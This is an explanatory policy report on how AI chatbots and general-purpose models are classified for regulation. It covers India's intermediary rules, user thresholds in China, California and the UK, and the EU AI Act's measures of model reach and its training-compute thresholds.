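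The Act defines an intermediary "with respect to any particular electronic records", which suggests that a chatbot could be an intermediary for some content and not for other content. When a user uploads a contract and the chatbot stores it, the company is holding a record on someone else's behalf. That is harder to say of an answer the model has just written. The broad phrase "any service with respect to that record" might cover a summary of the contract, but it fits less well when a user asks for a poem and supplies only the request.

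Being an intermediary wouldn't guarantee immunity either. Section 79 protects companies that don't initiate a transmission, choose who receives it or modify the information in it, as Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) explains. A company whose model composes the answer would struggle to show that it hadn't modified the information.

Even a chatbot that did qualify would normally stay out of the higher tier, because its main purpose is conversation between a person and a model, while the rules require interaction between two or more users. It could have 100 million Indian accounts and still not be a significant social media intermediary. If people could also share content with one another through the chatbot, MeitY could try to use Rule 6, but it would have to show a risk to one of the interests that the rule lists. A chatbot inside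 WhatsApp or Instagram, however, belongs to a service already in the tier.

### Proposals for further reform

MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) opened a consultation in March on draft rules that would strengthen compliance with the ministry's advisories and directions. Under the proposed Rule 3(4), intermediaries that ignored these documents would risk legal action. The ministry could then create new duties by publishing an advisory, without amending the rules. CCG, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, argues that this exceeds the ministry's powers under the Act and bypasses the requirement to lay rules before parliament. In August an official said the ministry might adopt this part of the draft separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

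Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports that an advisory from early December calls on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users affected, but doesn't cover blocking orders under a separate section of the Act. This advisory would help users challenge the government, although the same power could also produce advisories that restrict users.

The government is also reconsidering which companies should have immunity. In September it questioned whether Meta is an intermediary for the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026). MeitY wrote in its 2021 guide that labelling advertisements doesn't change a company's basic character as an intermediary.

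A larger change would end the blanket immunity of social media platforms that use algorithms to rank, promote or suppress users' posts. Unnamed officials described the idea to Business Standard in November 2026 and said that messaging services which don't interfere with content would keep their protection. The talks are at an early stage, and the change would require amending the Act. Immunity would then depend on what a service does with content instead of its size, so a video app that ranks posts for 100,000 users could lose the protection that a messaging service with 500 million users keeps.

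### User counts in China, California and the UK

Other governments have written user thresholds specifically for AI products, which avoids having to decide whether a chatbot is an intermediary. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft required a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A companion app with 300,000 registered users and 150,000 monthly active users would need an assessment under the second threshold, even though it falls short of the first.

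California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies that produce a generative AI system with more than one million monthly visitors or users, if the public can use it in the state. They must provide a free tool for detecting images, video and audio made with their system, and embed hidden information about where that content came from. A 2025 amendment postponed these duties from January to August 2026. It also added duties, starting in 2027, for social networks, search engines and some other platforms with more than two million monthly users.

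The UK's Online Safety Act classifies services by both user numbers and features. Under regulations from 2025, a service is in Category 1, which carries the heaviest duties, if it has more than 34 million monthly UK users and a system that recommends content. If users can also forward or share content, the threshold falls to seven million. The reasoning is that recommendation and sharing help harmful posts spread, so a smaller service with both functions may be as dangerous as a larger one without sharing.

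The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged these regulations because they could put the encyclopedia in Category 1. It objected especially to a duty to let users verify their identity and block contributions from people who haven't. Wikipedia depends on volunteers, many of them anonymous, who correct one another's work, and such blocking could stop an unverified editor from fixing a false statement. The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025 but warned that its decision didn't permit either the government or the regulator Ofcom to apply the regime in a way that would seriously impede Wikipedia's work. Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia belonged in Category 1.

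## Counting a model's users: reach inside the EU AI Act

The rules described so far count service reach, the number of people who use a product such as ChatGPT, whatever model runs inside it. A regulator could instead count model reach, the number of people who interact directly with a given model through all the products and interfaces that offer it. The two numbers can be very different.

If 1,000 companies each built an app on the same model, and each app had 100,000 users in the EU, every app would be far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million, but the model could have 100 million users. If OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT's search feature, the service would keep its 159.1 million monthly users, while the new model would go from no users to many millions overnight.

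The AI Act's top tier is for models, so the relevant number is a model's reach. The Act refers to reach in several places but doesn't specify how to count it or whether high enough reach alone could put a model in the tier.

### What the Act says about reach

*Recital 110* in the European Commission's edition of the Act states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Its examples include some harms that grow with wide use, such as the spread of discriminatory content, and others that a few users could cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Under *Recital 111*, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has either high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

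Recitals only explain a law, while its articles and annexes contain the binding rules. Besides setting the compute presumption, Article 51 in the European Commission's consolidated text lets the Commission place a model in the tier by decision if it has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision, and the last two, (f) and (g) in Prighter's copy, concern reach. Criterion (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the model has been "made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

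The presumption in (f) is much weaker than the one for compute. A model that passes 10,000 business users has met only one of seven criteria and stays out of the tier until the Commission adopts a decision.

The threshold is also a rather odd measure of reach, because a model available to 10,000 two-person design studios would meet it, but a model that runs only in its developer's own chatbot, with 30 million consumers, would not. The phrase "made available to" suggests that the businesses needn't use the model. An open-weight model that people can download without registering may have no registered business users.

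It is less clear whether reach can ever be enough without advanced capabilities. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact ..." of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The definition mentions reach only afterwards, as one reason why such a risk might have a significant impact on the EU market. For example, an ageing chatbot model with 80 million users might have a slight political bias. Read literally, the definition excludes this bias from systemic risk however many people use the model, because much weaker models can be biased too.

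Kutterer (2024) noticed this problem in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, soon after the political deal on the Act. She pointed out that most of the risks OpenAI had listed for GPT-4, then its most advanced model, had already appeared in smaller predecessors. She asked whether the law would ignore such familiar risks even if they became systemic, and called the definitions tautological.

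There is a good argument that a model can be designated without frontier capabilities. Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities *or* impact, and the words "or impact" would add little if a model always needed frontier capabilities as well. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, accepts that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks, "for example through reach". In preliminary remarks on AI agents, the Commission also wrote that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. The Commission therefore seems to think that a single Annex XIII criterion can sometimes decide a designation, although autonomy and tool use are capabilities, not measures of reach.

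But the European Commission acknowledges in its own guidelines on these rules that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. If the Commission designated the ageing chatbot model for its reach alone, the provider would have a serious argument against the designation in court.

### How reach lost its place as a trigger

The Act's text on reach is untidy partly because reach had a much larger role during the negotiations. In late 2023 Spain held the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Euractiv, an EU politics news site, reported that the presidency shared a paper of possible compromises on 17 October, a week before a round of talks with the Parliament and the Commission.

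The paper proposed three tiers, according to *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by the European AI Forum, an industry association. All foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models, would have transparency duties. "Very capable" models, identified by compute, would have more duties. The third tier was for widely used general-purpose AI *systems*, identified by their number of registered business or retail users. The law firm CMS describes these as systems "built on foundation models and used at scale".

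This third tier would have counted the users of a product, much as the DSA does. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper from the same month, Google asked legislators to drop the "at scale" tier because nobody had identified a specific risk that it addressed. The European AI Forum disliked fixed numerical thresholds in general because they need constant updating and are easy to get around. It preferred lighter duties for developers that publish their models and documentation.

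Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* reports that a deal on tiers seemed close after the talks on 24 October. But by the end of November, France, Germany and Italy were opposing the presidency's approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

The presidency's text of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), had a single upper tier, which a model could enter through either compute or reach. A model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and to have a significant impact on the market if it had 10,000 registered business users. On either route, the provider would have had much the same duty to notify the Commission, and the same chance to contest the result,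 as under the final Act's compute threshold. The draft counted a model's business users, whereas the October paper had counted the users of systems.

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. The final Act lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and moved the threshold of 10,000 business users to Annex XIII, where meeting it no longer triggers anything automatically. Recital 111 still has the draft's wording about impact "due to its reach", which is probably why it describes a route into the tier even though Article 51 doesn't include that route.

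This history supports both readings of the definition. The November draft already tied systemic risk to high-impact capabilities and still let reach alone trigger designation, so its drafters can't have thought the definition ruled reach out. But the legislators then removed that trigger, which a court could take as a sign that they wanted reach to matter less.

### Stanford's proposal to measure impact

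On 1 December, a week before the deal, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published a proposal that relied on impact even more than the Spanish draft. All foundation models would have transparency duties. Those with a demonstrated impact on society would also need outside audits, reports of harmful incidents and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The researchers presented this as a possible compromise between the negotiators, not as their ideal law.

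They suggested seven measures that could serve as proxies for impact. Some use the Act's category of "high-risk" systems, which covers AI in sensitive areas such as hiring.

| Measure of impact | Who could supply the number |
|---|---|
| Customers paying for the model | The model's developer |
| AI applications built on the model | Developers and distributors together, or a regulator that surveys the market |
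| High-risk systems built on the model | An EU register in which each high-risk system names its model |
| Users of all the applications | Developers and distributors together, or a regulator that surveys the market |
| Users of the high-risk systems | The same EU register |
| High-risk areas in which those systems operate | The same EU register |
| Queries sent to the model | Developers and distributors together, or a regulator that surveys the market |

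The choice of which users to count can change which model has the greater reach. Suppose 4,000 recruiters use one model to screen 2 million job applicants, while 20 million people use another to write birthday messages. The birthday model has more users in total, but only the recruitment model has users of a high-risk system. Neither measure clearly includes the 2 million applicants, who may never type anything into the system and have the most to lose from its mistakes.

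Open models are harder to track because their developers don't see who uses them. The Stanford researchers compared them to scientific papers. An author can't see who reads a paper, but a service such as Google Scholar can count the papers that cite it. If every company had to declare which models its products depend on, a regulator could count those declarations in the same way. This would give a good count of applications, but not of people unless the companies also reported their users.

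The proposal set no threshold, because too little was public about how widely companies and consumers used each model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would choose the threshold and could change it quickly. If nobody had found a satisfactory measure of impact by the time the Act took effect, the law could use another kind of measure instead, and in practice the legislators chose compute.

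### A method for counting a model's users

The most detailed attempt to make reach measurable came two years later in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Outside experts wrote the study, and their proposals don't represent the Commission's position.

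A user count could help to catch the harm from biased chatbots. Chatbots influence what information people see and how they see it, so a bias in a model can slowly change what its users believe. The effect on any one person may be tiny. But if one user in 1,000 changes their mind about a policy after a year with a slightly biased chatbot, that is 20 people for a model with 20,000 users and 50,000 people for a model with 50 million.

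The study's examples are a model that tends to argue against AI regulation, one that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, one that treats American customs as normal everywhere, and one that misleads people about climate change. None of these cases requires an advanced model or a malicious user. Röttger and colleagues don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think its harms are "almost certainly materialising right now". They offer no measurements of changed opinions to support this, so their confidence rests on how common both biases and chatbots are.

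It also matters that the users share one model. Ten models with five million users each might have different biases that partly cancel out, while a single model with 50 million users influences all of them in the same direction. This is a better reason for counting users per model than the number of people exposed. The reason is weaker if rival models have similar biases, as they may when their developers train them on much the same text.

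Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes people who prompt a chatbot, upload a document for analysis or generate an image, but not people who read an AI-written article, see an AI-generated advertisement or have their email sorted by an AI spam filter. Without this limit, nearly every internet user would count toward every major model's reach, and the number couldn't be used to tell models apart.

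The limit, though, leaves out people who read a model's output without using the model themselves. If five editors at a news site use a model to write articles for three million readers, the model's reach through that site is five. This is a large omission in a study of how models shape what the public believes, and it could grow if more of what people read comes from models.

To measure direct interaction, the study proposes a slightly different count for each way of using a model:

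- For people with an account, the number who send the model more than N requests in a given period, such as a month.
- For people without an account, the number of IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) that send more than N requests.
- For an application programming interface (API), through which other software can use the model, the number of API customers who make more than N requests.

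N should be above one, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. IP addresses are less exact than accounts because one person may use several addresses. Counting API customers is less exact still, because one customer may be a student and another a company whose app has a million users. The study therefore proposes that companies running such apps report how many users they have.

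Röttger and colleagues reject several easier measures that anyone can look up, including how often people have downloaded a model, searched for its name or mentioned it on social media. Download counts don't reliably show how many people use a model, because one company could download it once and offer it to two million people, while 10,000 students could download it and never open it. Download counts also don't show how many users are in the EU or when people stop using a model, and they don't exist for closed models. Some public measures, such as social media mentions, are easy to inflate.

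Surveys would let a regulator avoid relying on companies' figures, but most ChatGPT users don't know which version of which model is answering them. The regulator would also have to repeat a large EU-wide survey every month or so, which would be expensive. The study concludes that the numbers have to come from the companies that offer the models.

### Adding up the reports

The proposal has two thresholds. The first, probably in the thousands of users, determines which companies must report. The researchers expect it to cover hundreds of companies, which would send the regulator a monthly file with the user numbers for each model they offer. The regulator would add up each model's numbers across companies and compare the total with the second threshold, probably in the millions. Above that threshold, reach would count as a factor in deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk.

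The following invented example assumes a second threshold of five million users.

| Company that reports | What it counts | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, for its own chatbot | Accounts | 3,000,000 |
| Developer, for its own chatbot | IP addresses without an account | 400,000 |
| Developer, for its API | API customers | 20,000 |
| Tutoring app that uses the developer's API | Accounts | 1,200,000 |
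| Cloud company that also offers the model | API customers | 10,000 |
| Office software that uses the cloud company's API | Accounts | 900,000 |
| **Total** | | **5,530,000** |

If only the developer and the cloud company had reported, the count would have been 3.43 million users, because the 2.1 million people who use the tutoring app and the office software would have appeared as two API customers. With reports from those two customers, the total passes the threshold.

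However, the total counts some people twice. Suppose 600,000 people use both the chatbot and the tutoring app, and 5,000 programmers use both the chatbot and the developer's API. The total also counts the tutoring and office companies as API customers on top of their own users, which adds two more duplicates. Removing these duplicates leaves 4,924,998 people, just under the threshold.

Röttger and colleagues identify these three kinds of double counting and think their overall effect is probably negligible. That is clearly right for the two companies, but less certain for people who use the same model in several products, who make up about 11% of the total in this example. The regulator couldn't easily remove them because it would receive totals rather than names, and matching people across companies would require a lot of personal data.

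The count can also be too low. If N is five, a student who sends the model four requests through the chatbot and four through the tutoring app isn't counted, although eight requests through a single product would have been enough. Neither error matters much for a model with 50 million users, but near the threshold the regulator would need to treat the total as an estimate.

The scheme also has a legal gap. The study uses "provider" for any company that makes a model available to users, including the tutoring app. Under the AI Act, a model's provider is normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. The Act's notification rule concerns training compute, and Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Commission could require monthly user numbers from the other companies. Without those numbers, the Commission would have only the developer's own figures, which total 3.42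 million.

### Whether designation would help

Röttger and colleagues admit that a reach trigger would have drawbacks even if users could be counted reliably. It would impose duties on more companies, including some whose models are far from the frontier, and might distract from the dangers of the most capable models. The regulator would need experts on social bias as well as experts on weapons and hacking. Some governments would also see a rule about bias as political interference, which would make the Act more contentious.

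They also asked whether the top tier's duties would reduce the harms they describe, and looked at the third draft of the code of practice, which sets out how providers can comply. All four risks that the draft singled out came from advanced capabilities. It listed discrimination and harm to democratic processes only as further risks that providers might consider. Some of its measures, such as protecting the model against theft, would do little to reduce political bias in a popular chatbot.

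Röttger and colleagues still think the duties are compatible with risks from reach, because most are general enough to cover them. A provider that has to report on its model's risks could test for bias and include the results, but it wouldn't have to. If the Commission designated a model for its reach and the provider then assessed only hacking and biological weapons, the designation would not serve its purpose.

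### Designation after release

The strongest objection to counting a model's users is that nobody can do it until the model is on the market, whereas a developer can measure compute and test capabilities beforehand. Google made this point in its 2023 paper and added that harmful capabilities drive risk, however many users a model has. A few officials could do great damage with a bad model in a critical sector, while millions of people might use another model only for trivial tasks. But Google conceded that the probability of harm from a known risk might rise as more people use a system.

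Röttger and colleagues have a good reply for the harms they study, which is that a biased model doesn't distort public opinion until people use it. The risk also builds up gradually, which gives a regulator some time to notice and respond. The Stanford researchers similarly argue that governments should scrutinise technology because of its impact on people, and they cite the DSA as a law that already does so.

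The reply doesn't work for sudden harms. If a model can help one person make a biological weapon, a regulator that waits for it to reach five million users will act far too late. Röttger and colleagues would agree, since they propose reach as a supplement to tests of capability.

Even when harms are gradual, a model can gain users very quickly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by January 2023 it had more than 100 million users, as Kutterer notes. A new model inside an established product could pass a threshold of five million users on its first day, though the developer could predict this from the product's existing users. Recital 111 allows for such forecasts because it lets thresholds take account of how a company will release a model and how many users it "may affect". Forecasts would allow some designations to happen before release, but they wouldn't help with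 an unknown start-up whose app suddenly becomes popular.

Open-weight models are harder to correct. By the time one has millions of users, copies may be running at hundreds of companies. The developer can publish a less biased version but can't make anyone switch to it.

Closed models have the opposite problem, because their developers can replace them before a regulator finishes its work. The Commission designated ChatGPT ten months after OpenAI disclosed its search audience, but the service still existed by then. A decision about a single model could easily take as long, and by then most of its users might be using its successor.

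## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. A developer can estimate compute in advance, so there is no need to wait for user numbers.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes during training.

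The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The training program then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust it. This backward pass takes about four more operations per parameter: two to work out how the parameter affected the error, and two to carry the error back to the previous layer.

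At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 37% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the total is about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. Meta trained two of its Llama models at roughly these scales in 2024.

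"Mixture-of-experts" models contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token skips add no computation, so N in the formula should include only the active ones. In the last row of the table, counting all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 15 times the correct figure, and would wrongly put the model above the threshold.

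| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | EU threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| 405 billion parameters | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |
| Invented mixture of experts, 600 billion parameters | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | Below |

Analysts can also work out compute from the hardware. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and they run for 60 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, uses one method or the other when companies disclose enough details. When they don't, it estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. These estimates can't help test whether compute predicts capability, because they are based on that assumption.

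### The EU's two compute thresholds

The EU uses the lower of its two compute thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a copy of a 2025 Commission press release, describes general-purpose models as those that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. A model with 10 billion parameters passes 10^23 FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. A weather-forecasting model wouldn't meet the description, however much compute it took, because it doesn't generate language. The description is only an indicator, since the Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform.

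The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds the higher number, 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 111, the total includes compute for all activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as pre-training (the long first stage, on huge amounts of text), generating artificial training data, and fine-tuning. The Commission's 2025 guidelines follow this cumulative approach. Compute used to run the finished model for customers doesn't count.

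Counting compute cumulatively can determine whether a model is in the tier. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and leaves it below the threshold. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from how well it did. The model generates 3 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes two operations per parameter per token, and learning from them takes another six. This adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.14 × 10^25, above the threshold.

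The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can fall long before a model is finished. A company that finalizes its plans on 1 March for a training run ending in September would normally have to give notice by mid-March. The European Commission says companies file the notification through EU SEND, a secure online platform.

A developer might use 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a training run that goes badly and produces a model no better than those of three years earlier. The compute threshold would still apply to that model, but the developer could contest the presumption with a good argument that the model lacks the capabilities the tier is meant to cover.

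The Commission would amend the number through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without the full legislative process. Outside experts helped it prepare its guidelines, and its Joint Research Centre published their work as six studies in October 2025. One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, deals with compute, and the others cover subjects such as capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach, so the preparatory work didn't treat compute as sufficient on its own.

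### The case for compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made one of the fullest cases for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They argued that compute was the most suitable measure then available for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny, but they didn't think it should determine which safeguards a model needs.

The case depends on four premises:

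- Models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable.
- The developer knows the amount before release.
- Compute is expensive and countable, so regulators can check it and a large training run is hard to hide.
- Only well-funded companies can afford to pass a high threshold, so small firms are spared the extra duties.

Governments adopted training compute as a stand-in for capability. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU settled on a threshold of 10^25 soon afterwards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later put the same 10^26 figure into state law. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, February 2025) described compute as the common first measure for identifying models that need more oversight.

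### How closely capability follows compute

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, accepts that making models bigger has been the most dependable way to improve them. But she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and is changing too quickly to support a fixed threshold. As one example, she notes that a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

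Comparing Falcon and the small Llama by size alone overstates the weakness of compute as a measure of capability, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion. Falcon therefore took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama about 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon is more than 22 times as large but took only about five times as much compute. Even so, Falcon performed worse than Llama, although its greater training compute implied that it should be the better model.

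Llama was also about seven months newer. In another of Hooker's examples, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion but is almost two years older. These cases suggest that compute may be a reasonable guide to which of two models from the same period is more capable, but is a poor guide across several years.

Newer models do more with the same compute because developers have improved their data and methods. Hooker's examples include removing duplicates from the training text, choosing better examples and fine-tuning models to follow instructions. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues used results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that, overall, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to 14 months.

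If that rate continued, a level of ability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take only about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. A model could then match an earlier model in the EU's top tier while using less than a twentieth of the threshold compute.

Whether this is a failure of the rule depends on the kind of danger. The Act's top tier is for models that match the most advanced ones, so a model that has fallen three years behind arguably shouldn't be in it. The European Commission adds that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models, which would make older abilities less dangerous. That is plausible for harms like fake product reviews, which websites can learn to detect, but less convincing for help with a biological weapon, because the weapon would be just as deadly even if a newer model could give better help.

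Reinforcement learning further complicates the relationship between training compute and capability, because it can greatly improve a model's reasoning with less compute than a larger pre-training run would take. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5, the newer and more capable model, because it had concentrated on improving the later stages of training. More compute within each stage may still have helped, but ranking the two models by total training compute would have put the less capable one first.

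A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by giving it more compute for each query, for example by letting it reason for longer or try several solutions. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens while solving a problem, which takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. If it writes a million tokens instead, it uses 100 times as much compute and may solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong, even though its training compute is the same.

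The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the consequences depend on how developers use this extra compute. If they spend most of it running the model for customers, training compute becomes a much worse guide to what the model can do, and rules that rely on it could stop working. If they use it internally to produce better training data, the effects are less clear. The AI Act counts compute used this way towards its threshold.

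Hooker also argues more generally that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. She says nobody has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. She notes that some harms, such as leaking private information from training data, occur in models far below either threshold.

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is only an initial filter. It doesn't need to predict exactly what a model can do, because tests and risk assessments can establish that afterwards. This reasoning works for models above the threshold, since the tests can show that a model is harmless. But a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested. The European Commission can designate such a model by decision, but it has to notice the model first.

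### Knowing and checking the figure

The strongest premise is that developers know their compute before release. Before a large training run, they have to reserve chips, prepare data and choose the model's size, all of which determine how much compute the run will take. Later decisions can still change the total, as in the example above, where reinforcement learning took the model past the threshold. The original developer also can't know how much compute other companies will use to modify its model.

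Training compute may be hard to count. Raman and colleagues noted that no standard method existed for measuring it, and Hooker warned that vague definitions of FLOP leave loopholes. A provider that trains 20 small experimental models before its large one could disagree with a regulator about how many of them improved the final product. The EU's cumulative definition settles some of these questions, but a company close to the threshold still has some room for judgement.

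The Commission also depends on companies to report their own compute. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders in November 2026 to build up the capacity to verify such claims.

Verifying reported training compute seems feasible in principle because there are two ways to calculate it. Suppose a company reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP based on the number of parameters and tokens, but its records show that 20,000 chips ran for 60 days, enough for about 4.1 × 10^25. The company might have a good explanation, such as failed runs or work on another model, but the regulator could spot the discrepancy and ask about it, which it couldn't do with a single reported total.

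A large training run is harder to hide because paying for it creates contracts, electricity bills and records of chip purchases. The European Commission, citing a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, said that training a model at the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations costs tens of millions of euros. As better chips make computation cheaper, more small firms can afford to reach that threshold, so it exempts fewer of them.

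### How many models pass the thresholds

When the Commission wrote its first questions and answers on the Act, only a few companies were developing models in the top tier. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The true number is probably higher because, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains, the database depends on what companies publish. But some of the 33 may fall outside the EU's tier, since the list includes video generators and many of the figures are estimates.

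In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Biden's executive order, which set its threshold at 10^26, had ended weeks earlier.

Forecasts suggest both groups will grow quickly. Epoch AI extrapolated from past trends, while *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave ranges for the end of 2028.

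| Compute threshold | Number of models | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | Already identified | Epoch AI |
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 | End of 2028 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 30 | Start of 2027 | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 | End of 2028 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10^26 FLOP | More than 200 | Start of 2030 | Epoch AI |

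Epoch AI's forecasts cover only notable models, so the total could be higher. But they count models, not companies. If 150 models passed 10^25 FLOP and 15 companies had made ten each, the tier would still be fairly small, and each company could reuse much of its safety work across models. If the 150 models came from 100 companies, the premise that a compute threshold spares small firms would be much weaker.

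### Whether the EU's threshold is out of date

The growth in these numbers led to a dispute about the EU's threshold before the Commission could enforce it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Act already allows rebuttal in exceptional cases, so the experts presumably wanted something easier to use.

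Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. He wrote that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. The EU amended the Act that July, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

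The strongest reason to raise the threshold is that the tier is supposed to contain the most advanced models. If it contains more than 100 models, many will be well behind the frontier, and the AI Office will have less time for each. A company may also have to pay to assess risks that more capable models already pose.

A higher threshold wouldn't stay selective for long. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, Epoch AI's forecast implies that about 30 models would be in the tier by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is close to the 33 models Epoch AI has identified above the present threshold. A higher threshold also wouldn't cover small models that become dangerous through better methods, and if anything would leave more of them out.

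Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically, so that the top tier always held a set percentage of the models released in a year. She would also combine several measures of performance into an index instead of relying on compute alone. The percentage would keep the tier from growing out of proportion to the market, but a developer couldn't know in advance whether its model belonged there. If the tier were the top 5%, a company that released a model in March might have to wait until December to find out.

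A threshold relative to the largest training run so far would avoid most of that delay. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, and its middle forecast was only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But one company's decision could change another's duties. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a model at 10^26 would be in the tier. Once a rival finished a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 and the first model would drop out, although it was no safer than before.

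Whether a compute threshold should be relative or fixed depends on the tier's purpose. A relative threshold suits unknown risks at the frontier, because nobody has yet seen what the largest models can do. It works poorly for known dangers, since a model that can help with a serious attack remains a problem after larger models appear. The AI Act uses one fixed threshold for both and relies on the Commission to correct mistakes.

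### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. In between, its AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and these remain its preferred first step. Providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

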